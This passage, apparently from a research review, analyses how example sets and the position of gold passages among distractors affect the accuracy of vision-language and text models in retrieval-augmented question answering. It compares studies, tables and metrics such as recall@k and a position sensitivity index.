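A newer study prevents both kinds of copying from succeeding. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, balanced the labels and gave every question in a task the same ten sets of examples. Within a set, a model that copies the last answer therefore gives the same answer to every question. In the main test, each task except counting has 240 images spread evenly over six answers, so always giving one answer would score 16.7%. The counting task has 200 images spread evenly over five answers, so the same strategy would score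 20%.

The tasks are to count an animal's legs, name its colour, identify the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faces, and describe where one object is relative to another. Some images are ordinary, while others show exceptions for which the usual answer is wrong, such as a three-legged peacock. With 16 examples, accuracy rose for all five models with roughly 30 billion parameters.

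| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

With examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. This gap suggests that the examples did more than teach the model to put its answer in curly brackets, which the scorer required, since that should have helped equally with both kinds of image. The model also can't just have learned to avoid the usual answer, because its accuracy on ordinary images would then have collapsed. The evidence is weaker for the direction task, where all the altered images face up or down, so examples with those labels may just have reminded the model that such answers were possible.

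In a further check on Qwen3-VL-32B, the researchers replaced the images in the examples with blank ones and kept the questions and answers.

| Examples | Counting legs | Colour | Sign shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 54.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| 16 with blank images | 28.4% | 76.2% | 81.5% |

The entire gain disappeared without the images, so the model was not just using the text. On ImageNet, by contrast, IDEFICS kept most of its gain when its similar examples had the wrong images. About half of the counting gain remained when the examples showed plain shapes instead of animals, so the examples did not have to look like the question to help.

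This is good evidence that recent models can learn from examples in a way that copying a fixed answer or voting can't explain. It doesn't show how much of the gain from retrieving similar examples would remain without copying, because Wang and colleagues did not choose examples for each question or compare balanced sets with unbalanced ones. Accuracy also varied with the example set. Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the examples' order from that of their content.

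The smaller versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, gained less from examples, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images. Even in larger models, examples did not reliably improve the counting of 8 to 16 simple shapes. Wang and colleagues therefore think that examples mainly lead a model to use a visual ability it already has, and do not reliably strengthen a weak one.

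## Why studies disagree about which positions are favoured

An evaluator needs to know which positions a reader favours to tell which scores a benchmark's layout inflates, but published studies disagree. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues found that their readers did best with the gold passage first, while Jung and Wang found that theirs did best with evidence at the end of a document. Models given solved examples often favour the last example. In *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), Jiayu Yao and colleagues report a consistent U-shaped pattern for both text and images.

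### Three positions and four models

Yao and colleagues gave each model one gold item and two distractors, with the gold item first, in the middle or last. The text task uses search queries and passages from MS MARCO, the chart task uses questions from ChartQA, and the mixed task uses image-paragraph pairs from VEGA. The table gives average accuracy over ten randomized runs.

| Task and model | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
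|---|---|---|---|
| Text, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.2% | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| Text, Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 32.0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Text, GPT-4o | 50.8% | 45.1% | 46.8% |
| Charts, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 59.1% | 55.1% | 55.9% |
| Charts, Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.6% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Charts, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22.6% | 21.0% | 20.2% |
| Charts, GPT-4o | 73.3% | 70.6% | 81.3% |
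| Mixed, MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 50.6% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| Mixed, Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.9% | 35.4% | 39.2% |
| Mixed, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 25.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% |
| Mixed, GPT-4o | 75.6% | 70.2% | 74.6% |

Accuracy was lowest in the middle in ten of the twelve rows. In the other two, Llama on charts and on mixed input, it declined from first to last. Most of the U-shapes were lopsided. Accuracy was highest at the first position in nine rows, and in six of the ten U-shaped rows it was less than 2 points higher at the last position than in the middle.

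Some of the disagreement is only about what to call the same pattern. Using lists of three passages, Jieyuan Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when the gold passage was in the middle for three of their six combinations of reader and benchmark. InternVL3-8B on InfoSeek, for example, scored 44.4% with the gold passage first, 28.8% with it second and 31.7% with it last. Yao and colleagues would count this as a U-shape. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues call it primacy, because the recovery at the end is much smaller than the initial drop and could be due to chance.

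GPT-4o's result on charts is a real difference, since its accuracy was 7.9 points higher with the gold chart last than with it first. If a retriever put the gold chart first for 70% of questions, in the middle for 20% and last for 10%, GPT-4o would score 73.6%, 1.5 points below its average over the three positions. The same split added 5.6 points to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score in the earlier InfoSeek example.

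### What the Position Sensitivity Index measures

Yao and colleagues summarize each model's results with a Position Sensitivity Index. (The index described earlier under the same name is a ratio, and this one is a difference.) If *A*(*i*) is accuracy with the gold item in position *i*, then

PSI = (1/*p*) × [sum of the *p* highest *A*(*i*)] − (1/*p*) × [sum of the *p* lowest *A*(*i*)]

With *p* = 1, this is the best position's accuracy minus the worst position's. For GPT-4o on charts it is 10.7 points.

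The index has no sign, so a preference for the first chart and an equally strong preference for the last one give the same value. An evaluator can't use it to tell whether a ranked list would raise or lower a model's score.

Chance also inflates the index, as it does any gap between the best and worst positions. If position had no effect and the accuracy at each of 20 positions had an independent standard error of 1 point, the best would still beat the worst by about 3.7 points on average. The table compares this chance value with the index that Yao and colleagues measured on ChartQA, all in percentage points.

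| Number of charts | Chance alone | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that position bias grows with the logarithm of the number of retrieved items. They report that a logarithmic curve fits Llama's results with an *R*² of 0.986, but this fit is not evidence of a real effect, because the values expected from chance alone fit a logarithmic curve even better (*R*² = 0.997).

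The size of the index is better evidence. For chance alone to produce the values at 20 charts, the standard error would have to be about 3 points, but accuracy in the three-item tests varied by only about 1 point between runs. That variation may not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and the paper does not report how many it used. Still, chance probably accounts for less than half of the measured index.

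The numbers in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables. The text says MiniCPM's index grew from about 1.8 points with three charts to 6.0 with 20, and GPT-4o's from 2.8 to 8.2. Both sets of figures are far below the table's values. The text puts the slope of the logarithmic curve between 0.030 and 0.040 for all four models, but refitting the curve to the table's values gives slopes from 0.022 for GPT-4o to 0.061 for Qwen2-VL. The text also describes Llama as relatively sensitive on mixed input, with an index of about 4.5 points, while the table gives 2.9, the lowest of the four. The tables are more trustworthy because their values for three items can be calculated from the reported accuracies.

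Two signed measures avoid both weaknesses of the index. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measure primacy and recency as accuracy in the first and last positions, respectively, minus accuracy in the middle. Because the researcher fixes these positions in advance, chance errors average out to zero. On charts, GPT-4o has a primacy of 2.7 points and a recency of 10.7, while Llama has a primacy of 1.5 and a recency of −0.8.

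*Mixing Matters* (2026) applies the same two measures to text models, moving the gold document through all ten positions in a list. In a control with a sham gold document, primacy was close to zero, as expected if the method does not create the effect.

### Slots and locations within a passage

Jung and Wang measured location, while Jieyuan Liu and colleagues measured slot. Both results could therefore hold for a reader that favours the first passage in a list and the last sentence of each passage.

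But models don't always favour the end of the context either. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) gave text models contexts of 50 short sentences and measured how much of each part the models used in their answers. They used later parts less and less, with no recovery at the end. Shuffling the sentences for 450 questions changed this distribution by only about 5%, so the decline wasn't mainly due to important facts coming first.

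Slot preferences can also favour the end. In *RAG-Stress*, Qwen3-8B adopted a false answer more often when the edited document came last. Whether a preference is for a slot or a location therefore doesn't predict its direction.

### Random and hard distractors

Position might matter more when the right passage isn't obvious from its content. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text models by placing the gold passage in every position among four or nine distractors. The distractors were either random passages or hard ones, which a keyword search ranked as relevant but did not contain the answer.

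The table shows how performance changed when the gold passage moved from first to last in a list of five. The questions came from people's Google searches.

| Model | Random distractors | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −1.16% | −12.45% |
| Solar-10.7B | −1.34% | −2.72% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +1.95% | +6.81% |

Hard distractors strengthened every model's preference without reversing it. With random distractors, none of these three models had a significant position effect, although the much smaller TinyLlama did. This suggests that larger models use position partly as a tie-breaker when several passages look relevant.

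Distractor difficulty may help explain why position effects vary so much in size. In Jieyuan Liu and colleagues' experiments with three passages, accuracy fell by 7 to 18 points between the first and last slots. In the nine rows of Yao and colleagues' results where the first position was best, it fell by only 1 to 4 points. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues took their distractors from the top of a strong retriever's results, while Yao and colleagues' mixed task used random ones. However, the distractors in Yao and colleagues' text task were on the same topic as the question, and accuracy fell no further there than in the mixed task. The tasks and models also differ, so distractors are at best part of the explanation.

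The order may hardly matter when the retrieved items all have similar content. In *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction*, Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to caption each image using four retrieved captions. The CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 103.4 with the most relevant caption first, 103.2 with it last and 103.9 with the captions in random order.

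GPT-2 did use the retrieved captions, since a version trained without them scored only 76.6. The most relevant caption also came first throughout its training, so if the model had learned to depend on that order, changing it should have lowered the score. The lack of a drop is still weak evidence against copying by position, because no single caption was the gold item and the four captions usually described similar scenes. A model that always copied from the first slot could therefore have scored about the same in any order.

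### Differences between models

Hutter and colleagues gave their models the same prompts, but Llama-2 and Solar did better with early passages and Mixtral did better with late ones, so the favoured position depends partly on the model. Work by Salvatore and colleagues suggests that training may be one reason, because the small models they trained developed recency or primacy depending on what the training task required.

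A model's preference can still change between experiments. In the "lost in the middle" study, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B favoured only the end of the list. Hutter and colleagues found the opposite for the same model, using questions from the same source. On HotpotQA, the model did best with the gold passage in the middle of a list of five, the reverse of a U-shape.

Differences in how full the context was may explain the first of these reversals. Veseli and colleagues placed short texts at the beginning, middle or end of inputs that filled between 6% and 100% of a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. They tested open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. Beyond that, primacy weakened while recency stayed fairly stable, so the models did best with evidence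 near the end.

This fits the results for Llama-2-7B, whose window is 4,096 tokens. The 20 passages that Nelson Liu and colleagues used nearly filled it, while five 100-word passages take up only about a fifth. But this explanation doesn't account for why Mixtral favours later passages, because five short passages fill only a tiny part of its much larger window.

Results for the Qwen family are just as mixed. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found that a text-only Qwen model favoured late positions when the other passages were random. But when Jieyuan Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a text-only task, it scored 63.6% with the gold passage first, 55.4% in the middle and 56.2% last. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B was almost equally accurate at every position in English, but not in Arabic, Japanese or Spanish.

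With images, the favoured position may depend on the task. The open models in Tian and colleagues' study generally did best on the last images when they had to answer a question about every image. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) asked a Qwen vision-language model to choose one of several images, and the model favoured the first. To check whether it was only favouring the label "A", the researchers replaced the letter labels with arbitrary codes. The model still chose the first image in 51.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

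Even the same reader can favour different positions on different data. With 20 passages from Encyclopedic-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.2 points higher with the gold passage last than with it in the middle. On the text-only task, it scored 3.6 points lower with the gold passage last. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, and Jieyuan Liu and colleagues do not commit to a cause.

### Where the question and the image stand

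Jieyuan Liu and colleagues put the image before the question and the passages in their prompts, so slot 0 is closest to the image. If that closeness caused the primacy, moving the image to the end of the prompt should reduce or reverse it. They decided in advance to reject this explanation if at least three quarters of the original gap between the first and last slots remained. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek and results from a separate test without the image.

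| Prompt | Gold in slot 0 | Gold in slot 4 | Gold in slot 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image before the passages | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Image after the passages | 44.0% | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| No image | 41.1% | 17.1% | 18.5% |

With the image at the end, the gap grew slightly, from 16.5 to 18.5 points, so closeness to the image is not the main cause of the primacy. But moving the image changed the shape of the curve, with accuracy in the middle going from 3.6 points above accuracy at the end to 3.6 points below it (interval 1.4 to 6.1). The same reader, questions and passages produced a steady decline with one prompt and a lopsided U-shape with another. This is some of the clearest evidence that prompt layout contributes to the disagreement between studies.

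Readers may also favour passages close to the question. This test can't rule that out, because the question always came before the passages. Closeness would fit two results that otherwise seem opposed. In these prompts, the question is next to slot 0, which the readers favoured. In prompts with solved examples, the new question comes after the examples, and models tend to favour the last example. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because in the main test of Nelson Liu and colleagues, the question came after the passages and GPT-3.5-Turbo still did best with the gold passage first. Running the gold-position test with the question before the passages, and again with it after them, would show how much closeness matters for multimodal readers.

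### Whether the image adds to the effect

Yao and colleagues conclude that combining images and text intensifies position bias. In their tables, the index was 1.0 point higher for mixed input than for text with MiniCPM, 0.9 higher with Llama and 0.1 higher with Qwen2-VL, but 0.3 lower with GPT-4o. The two tasks also use different datasets and kinds of distractor, so the images may not have caused these small differences.

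Jieyuan Liu and colleagues originally claimed that the multimodal setting made primacy 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. They had compared their benchmarks with a text-only task based on Google queries. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the gap between the first and last slots was 16.5 points on InfoSeek and 7.4 on the text-only task. Reviewers objected that the tasks differed in their questions and passages as well as in whether they included images. The researchers then repeated the multimodal tests with only the image removed, and withdrew the claim when the results did not support it.

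| Reader and benchmark | Gap with the image | Gap without the image | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InfoSeek | 16.5 points | 22.6 points | 6.0 (1.8 to 10.3) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Encyclopedic-VQA | 26.4 points | 29.8 points | 3.4 (−0.8 to 7.6) |
| InternVL3-8B, InfoSeek | 17.9 points | 19.2 points | 1.2 (−3.0 to 5.4) |

If the image were responsible for much of the primacy, the gap should have shrunk without the image. It grew in all three cases. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues conclude that the preference comes from how these readers process text. They do not claim that images reduce it, because two of the three increases have intervals that include zero and could be due to chance. They did not run this control on Qwen3-VL-8B.

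The result is harder to interpret because removing the image also removes the information that identifies the right passage. Position may then have more influence, as with hard distractors, because the content does less to distinguish the right passage from the others. This could hide a real tendency of images to strengthen primacy.

The individual answers are consistent with that concern. With the gold passage in slot 4, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 67 answers wrong that it had got right before the image was moved to the end, and 66 of these were also wrong with no image. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues suggest that using the image partly protects evidence outside slot 0, and that moving or removing the image weakens this protection. They limit the suggestion to InfoSeek because Encyclopedic-VQA showed no such pattern.

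A better control would replace the photograph with the name of its subject, such as "Dominus Flevit". The name would still identify the relevant passage, but the reader would have no image to process. If the gap were larger with the photograph than with the name, that would be evidence that the image strengthens primacy, provided the reader could recognize the subject in the photograph.

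## Whether the effect matters with real retrievers and stronger models

In most of the tests so far, the experimenter chose where to put the gold passage. An ordinary retriever may return several gold passages or none, mixed with distractors of varying quality, so position could matter much less in practice. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this view in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, a study of text-only models.

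### Reordering ordinary search results

Cuconasu and colleagues began with a controlled test. To measure how misleading a distractor is, they gave it to a model alone, with the instruction to decline if it did not contain the answer. Its distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE = 1 − P(the model declines)

They called a distractor hard if this was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They then moved one gold passage through a list of five. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy.

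| Distractors | Gold in slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard, in slot 2 | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard, in slot 4 | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

Moving the gold passage among weak distractors changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points here, and by up to 5 points across the controlled tests. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average and usually did more harm in the last position, where the gold passage had helped most.

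The realistic test used 1,500 other questions, 500 from each of three standard collections. Four models received the top five results from a retriever and reranker in different orders. One order put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where a gold passage had helped most, and another put them where a hard distractor had done the least harm.

| Model | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random | Best slots for gold | Safest slots for distractors |
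|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No order differed significantly from the random one. The result was the same with other retrievers and with ten passages, apart from one exception.

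Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to hard distractors, which also rank highly because they resemble the question. With the reranker, 53% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top five passages and 66% had one in the top ten. Moving the best-ranked passages into favoured slots therefore promotes hard distractors along with gold passages, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.

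Other work supports the premise that hard distractors lower accuracy. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) replaced hard competing passages with weaker ones while keeping the number and length of passages fixed. The share of responses that included the right answer rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, both small text models. Prompt length alone can't explain these gains.

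The sceptical conclusion is sound as advice on how to order passages in text systems like these, because even the most consistent effect in the results is small. Cuconasu and colleagues report that reversing the retriever's order, which puts the best passage next to the question at the end of the prompt, raised accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations of model, retriever and list length. The average gain was only 0.9 points, and the combinations share the same questions, so they are not 15 independent tests.

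The test had little chance of finding a larger benefit, though. In the controlled test with weak distractors, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 80.3% across the five slots and scored 82.7% in its best one. So even if every real list had a single gold passage and the retriever always ranked it first, the best order would beat a random one by only about 2.4 points. With 1,500 questions and a fifth of the answers changing between two orders, a difference below about 2.3 points would not be statistically significant.

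Passage order also matters less when a model can answer from memory. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72.1% on the three collections without any passages, barely below its scores with them. The same paper found stronger position effects for the smaller models on PopQA, whose questions concern obscure subjects and are hard for those models to answer from memory. InfoSeek is closer to PopQA in this respect, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to answer only about a fifth of InfoSeek questions from memory.

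### Answers that change behind equal averages

Equal averages would show that coincidences are rare only if the models answered mostly the same questions correctly in every order. Cuconasu and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, but their explanation, that gains and losses cancel out, implies that some did.

In their one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The gold passage, in slot 1, mentioned the 2002 Winter Games. The model answered 1996 when a hard distractor about the Summer Games was in slot 4, and 2002 when the distractor moved to slot 2. The correct answer depended on the order of the list, though strictly it was not a positional coincidence, since the gold passage never moved.

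The significance test gives a rough idea of how common such changes may be. Between the retriever's order and the random order, Qwen2.5-7B's score differed by 2.5 points, or 37 of 1,500 questions. For all-or-nothing answers, the Wilcoxon test that the researchers used reduces to McNemar's test, so a difference between *b* losses and *c* gains is non-significant at the 5% level if

|*b* − *c*| / √(*b* + *c*) < 1.96

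If the researchers pooled all the questions and used one random order for each, a net difference of 37 is not statistically significant only if at least 357 answers changed between right and wrong. At least 160 of the 1,028 answers that were correct in the retriever's order (16%) would then have been wrong in the random order. This estimate depends on the pooling assumption because the paper does not explain how the test combined the three collections. Some of the changes could come from a model's general sensitivity to small edits.

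*Stable-RAG* gives more direct evidence that a steady average can hide unstable answers. With MS-PoE, the position-adjusting method that Jung and Wang also tested, Llama 3 8B lost only 1.15 points of accuracy on one set of questions when the passages were shuffled. In a separate test with the same model and method but another retriever, Zhang and colleagues reordered only the distractors. This produced wrong answers in 31.4% of cases when the gold passage came first and 74.3% when it came last. Questions that the model always gets wrong would raise both rates equally, so they can't explain the difference.

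The number of questions also matters. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a reproduction study of document order in text systems, repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes from the same questions and found that small subsets can hide or exaggerate ordering effects. If a new order truly lowers accuracy by 2 points and changes a fifth of the answers, 95% of experiments would measure a drop within the range shown in the table.

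| Number of questions | Measured drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | −10 to 14 points |
| 500 | −2 to 6 points |
| 1,500 | 0 to 4 points |
| 5,000 | 1 to 3 points |

An experimenter with 50 questions could easily report a large gain, a large loss or no effect. *Lost in the Evidence?* also re-examines an industry study of realistic retrieval and attributes discrepancies to that study's small number of questions and its use of language models as judges. Both concerns are relevant to the work of Cuconasu and colleagues, who used 500 questions per collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the answers. The grading is probably the lesser problem, because a second model's grades closely matched Claude's on a sample of 300 answers. The reproduction study concludes that the effect of order depends strongly on the retriever and the model, which is a reason not to assume either a large or a negligible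 effect for systems in general.

### The retriever's own lists in image questions

Jieyuan Liu and colleagues ran a similar check with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the 254 InfoSeek questions with a gold passage in the retriever's top ten, they compared that passage's natural position with the first and last slots.

| Position of the gold passage | Accuracy | Difference from the retriever's order (95% interval) |
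|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order | 47.64% | – |
| First | 50.79% | +3.15 points (−0.39 to 6.69) |
| Last | 42.13% | −5.51 points (−9.84 to −1.18) |

Moving the gold passage to the front is called oracle reranking, because it requires knowing which passage is correct. It added a net 8 correct answers, which could be due to chance. Moving the passage to the end reduced the number of correct answers by a net 14, which probably isn't due to chance.

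The retriever's order therefore already captured most of the benefit of early placement, about 5.5 of the 8.7 points between last and first. A ranked list is close to the best arrangement for a reader that favours slot 0, so it is difficult to improve on, but many of the reader's correct answers may still depend on that order. The loss from moving the passage to the end shows that at least 14 of the 121 correct answers (12%) did, though the interval runs from about 2% to 21%.

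The researchers also tried diversifying the list, since ten near-identical passages may waste space. Their method, maximal marginal relevance, picks passages one at a time and chooses the passage *d* with the highest value of

λ × (similarity of *d* to the question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity of *d* to any passage already chosen)

They tried three values of λ with lists of five and ten. The largest gain was 1 point, and every interval included zero.

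Their evidence on reordering is the earlier test that reversed the order of the distractors and kept the gold passage last. It produced no clear change on InfoSeek or on Encyclopedic-VQA, where accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The test is weak evidence about reordering in practice, because it kept the gold passage in the position where this reader did worst. None of the three experiments compared the retriever's order with a random order of the same list, the comparison needed to match the text-only study.

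### Is recall@k the wrong metric?

Jieyuan Liu and colleagues reject recall@k because it ignores rank within the top *k*, and they recommend training rerankers to put the correct passage first. They also advise investing in readers instead of retrieval, because none of their three changes to the retrieved list clearly helped.

The paper's data support a weaker criticism. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47.6% of questions correctly when the retriever's top ten included a gold passage. Its accuracy over all 496 questions was 29.8%, which implies only about 11% when the top ten did not include one. Some of this difference probably arises because questions that are hard for the retriever are also hard for Qwen, but it is much larger than the 3 points from moving a retrieved gold passage to the front.

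Oracle reranking also had little room to help because it only rearranged the top ten passages. For another 100 questions, the retriever ranked a gold passage between 11 and 50. In the main experiment, accuracy with the gold passage first was at least 48% on the 354 questions with a gold passage in the top 50, which implies a little over 40% on these 100. If the reader otherwise gets about 11% of them right, perfectly reranking all 50 passages would add about 30 correct answers, or 6 percentage points over the whole sample. Jieyuan Liu and colleagues accept that learned rerankers might help, so their results do not rule out gains from better retrieval.

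A gold passage late in the list still helps, but less than one at the start. The reader scores 45.2% with the passage in slot 0 and 28.6% with it in slot 9. If the reader would score between 11% and 20% with no gold passage, the passage adds 25 to 34 points in slot 0 and 9 to 18 in slot 9, or between a third and a half as much.

Imagine two retrievers tested with a reader for which the last slot is worth exactly half:

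| Retriever | Gold in slot 0 | Gold in slot 9 | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | Recall weighted by slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

B has higher recall@10 and A has higher recall@1, but the reader does equally well with both. A weighted recall predicts this correctly, though it requires measuring the weights again for each reader and list length.

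Rewarding only rank one would also fail for questions that require two passages, since only one of them can be first. In a text-only test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) inserted two facts into a text of a million characters, and covering all the evidence required retrieving the 920 best-matching lines. In such a case, the retriever has to find both facts before their order can matter.

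### The strongest current models

A stronger reader might use every passage well enough for order to stop mattering. Some evidence supports this, since the gap between the first and last slots was smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-32B than for the 7B version. However, no published gold-position test appears to cover the strongest multimodal models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. In the closest text-only slot test, Li and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in English, which is small enough to be chance.

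*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. The benchmark has 15,000 human-written questions about charts, tables and complex pages in PDF documents. Nine models were given images of either the gold pages alone or a retriever's three top-ranked pages. Without any pages, no model scored above 21.4%, so memory plays a small part. The table shows accuracy on the test set, with half credit for partly correct answers.

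| Model | Gold pages only | Top three retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% |

To separate retrieval failures from reading failures, Sourati and colleagues looked at the 886 table and layout questions for which the top three retrieved pages included every gold page. On these questions, the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with gold pages alone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. When the retriever missed a gold page, the three stronger models lost 35 to 39 points, so missing pages lowered their scores far more than distractors did.

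The small losses do not rule out an effect of page order on these models, because the researchers did not vary the order. The retriever used for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra found 82.9% of gold pages in its top three and 63.1% at rank one, so about three quarters of the gold pages in the prompts had ranked first. If the prompts followed the ranking, a model could lose nothing when the gold page came first and 8 to 18 points when it came second or third, and still show an average loss of 1.9 to 4.2 points.

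For the Gemini models, the same arithmetic suggests that position is not the main problem. Their retriever ranked about 78% of the retrieved gold pages first. If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 70% of questions correctly with the gold page first and none with it later, it would lose only about 15 points, well short of 25.9. In 87% of the Gemini errors on these questions, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A model that copied from a distractor in a favoured position would be more likely to cite the wrong page. The Gemini 2.5 models are older than the Claude and GPT models in the comparison and used a different retriever.

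In any case, three pages allow only a small position effect. In Jieyuan Liu and colleagues' tests of a 7B reader on InfoSeek, the gap between the first and last slots was 7 points with three passages and 17 with ten or twenty. Sourati and colleagues also tested whole documents, but they split those longer than eight pages into batches and combined the findings, so the results do not show how a model treats the first and last pages of one long prompt.

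*RAG-Stress* varied position for several 2026 models, but only in text and only within a document. The table breaks down the earlier TriviaQA averages for how often models adopted the false answer under the strict instruction.

| System | False answer at the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.4% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% | 12.6% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
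| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.9% | 20.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| Average of seven large systems | 20.3% | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| Average of four small open models | 34.5% | 34.1% | 42.5% |

The difference between end and beginning averaged 5 points for the large systems and 8 for the small ones. It was close to zero for GPT-5.6 but about 11 points for Qwen3.8-Max, so capability alone doesn't seem to remove the preference. Zhou and colleagues give no confidence intervals for individual systems, so the smaller differences may be noise. With correct evidence, which usually agrees with what a capable model learned in training, the large systems' average accuracy stayed between 89.1% and 91.5% in all three locations.
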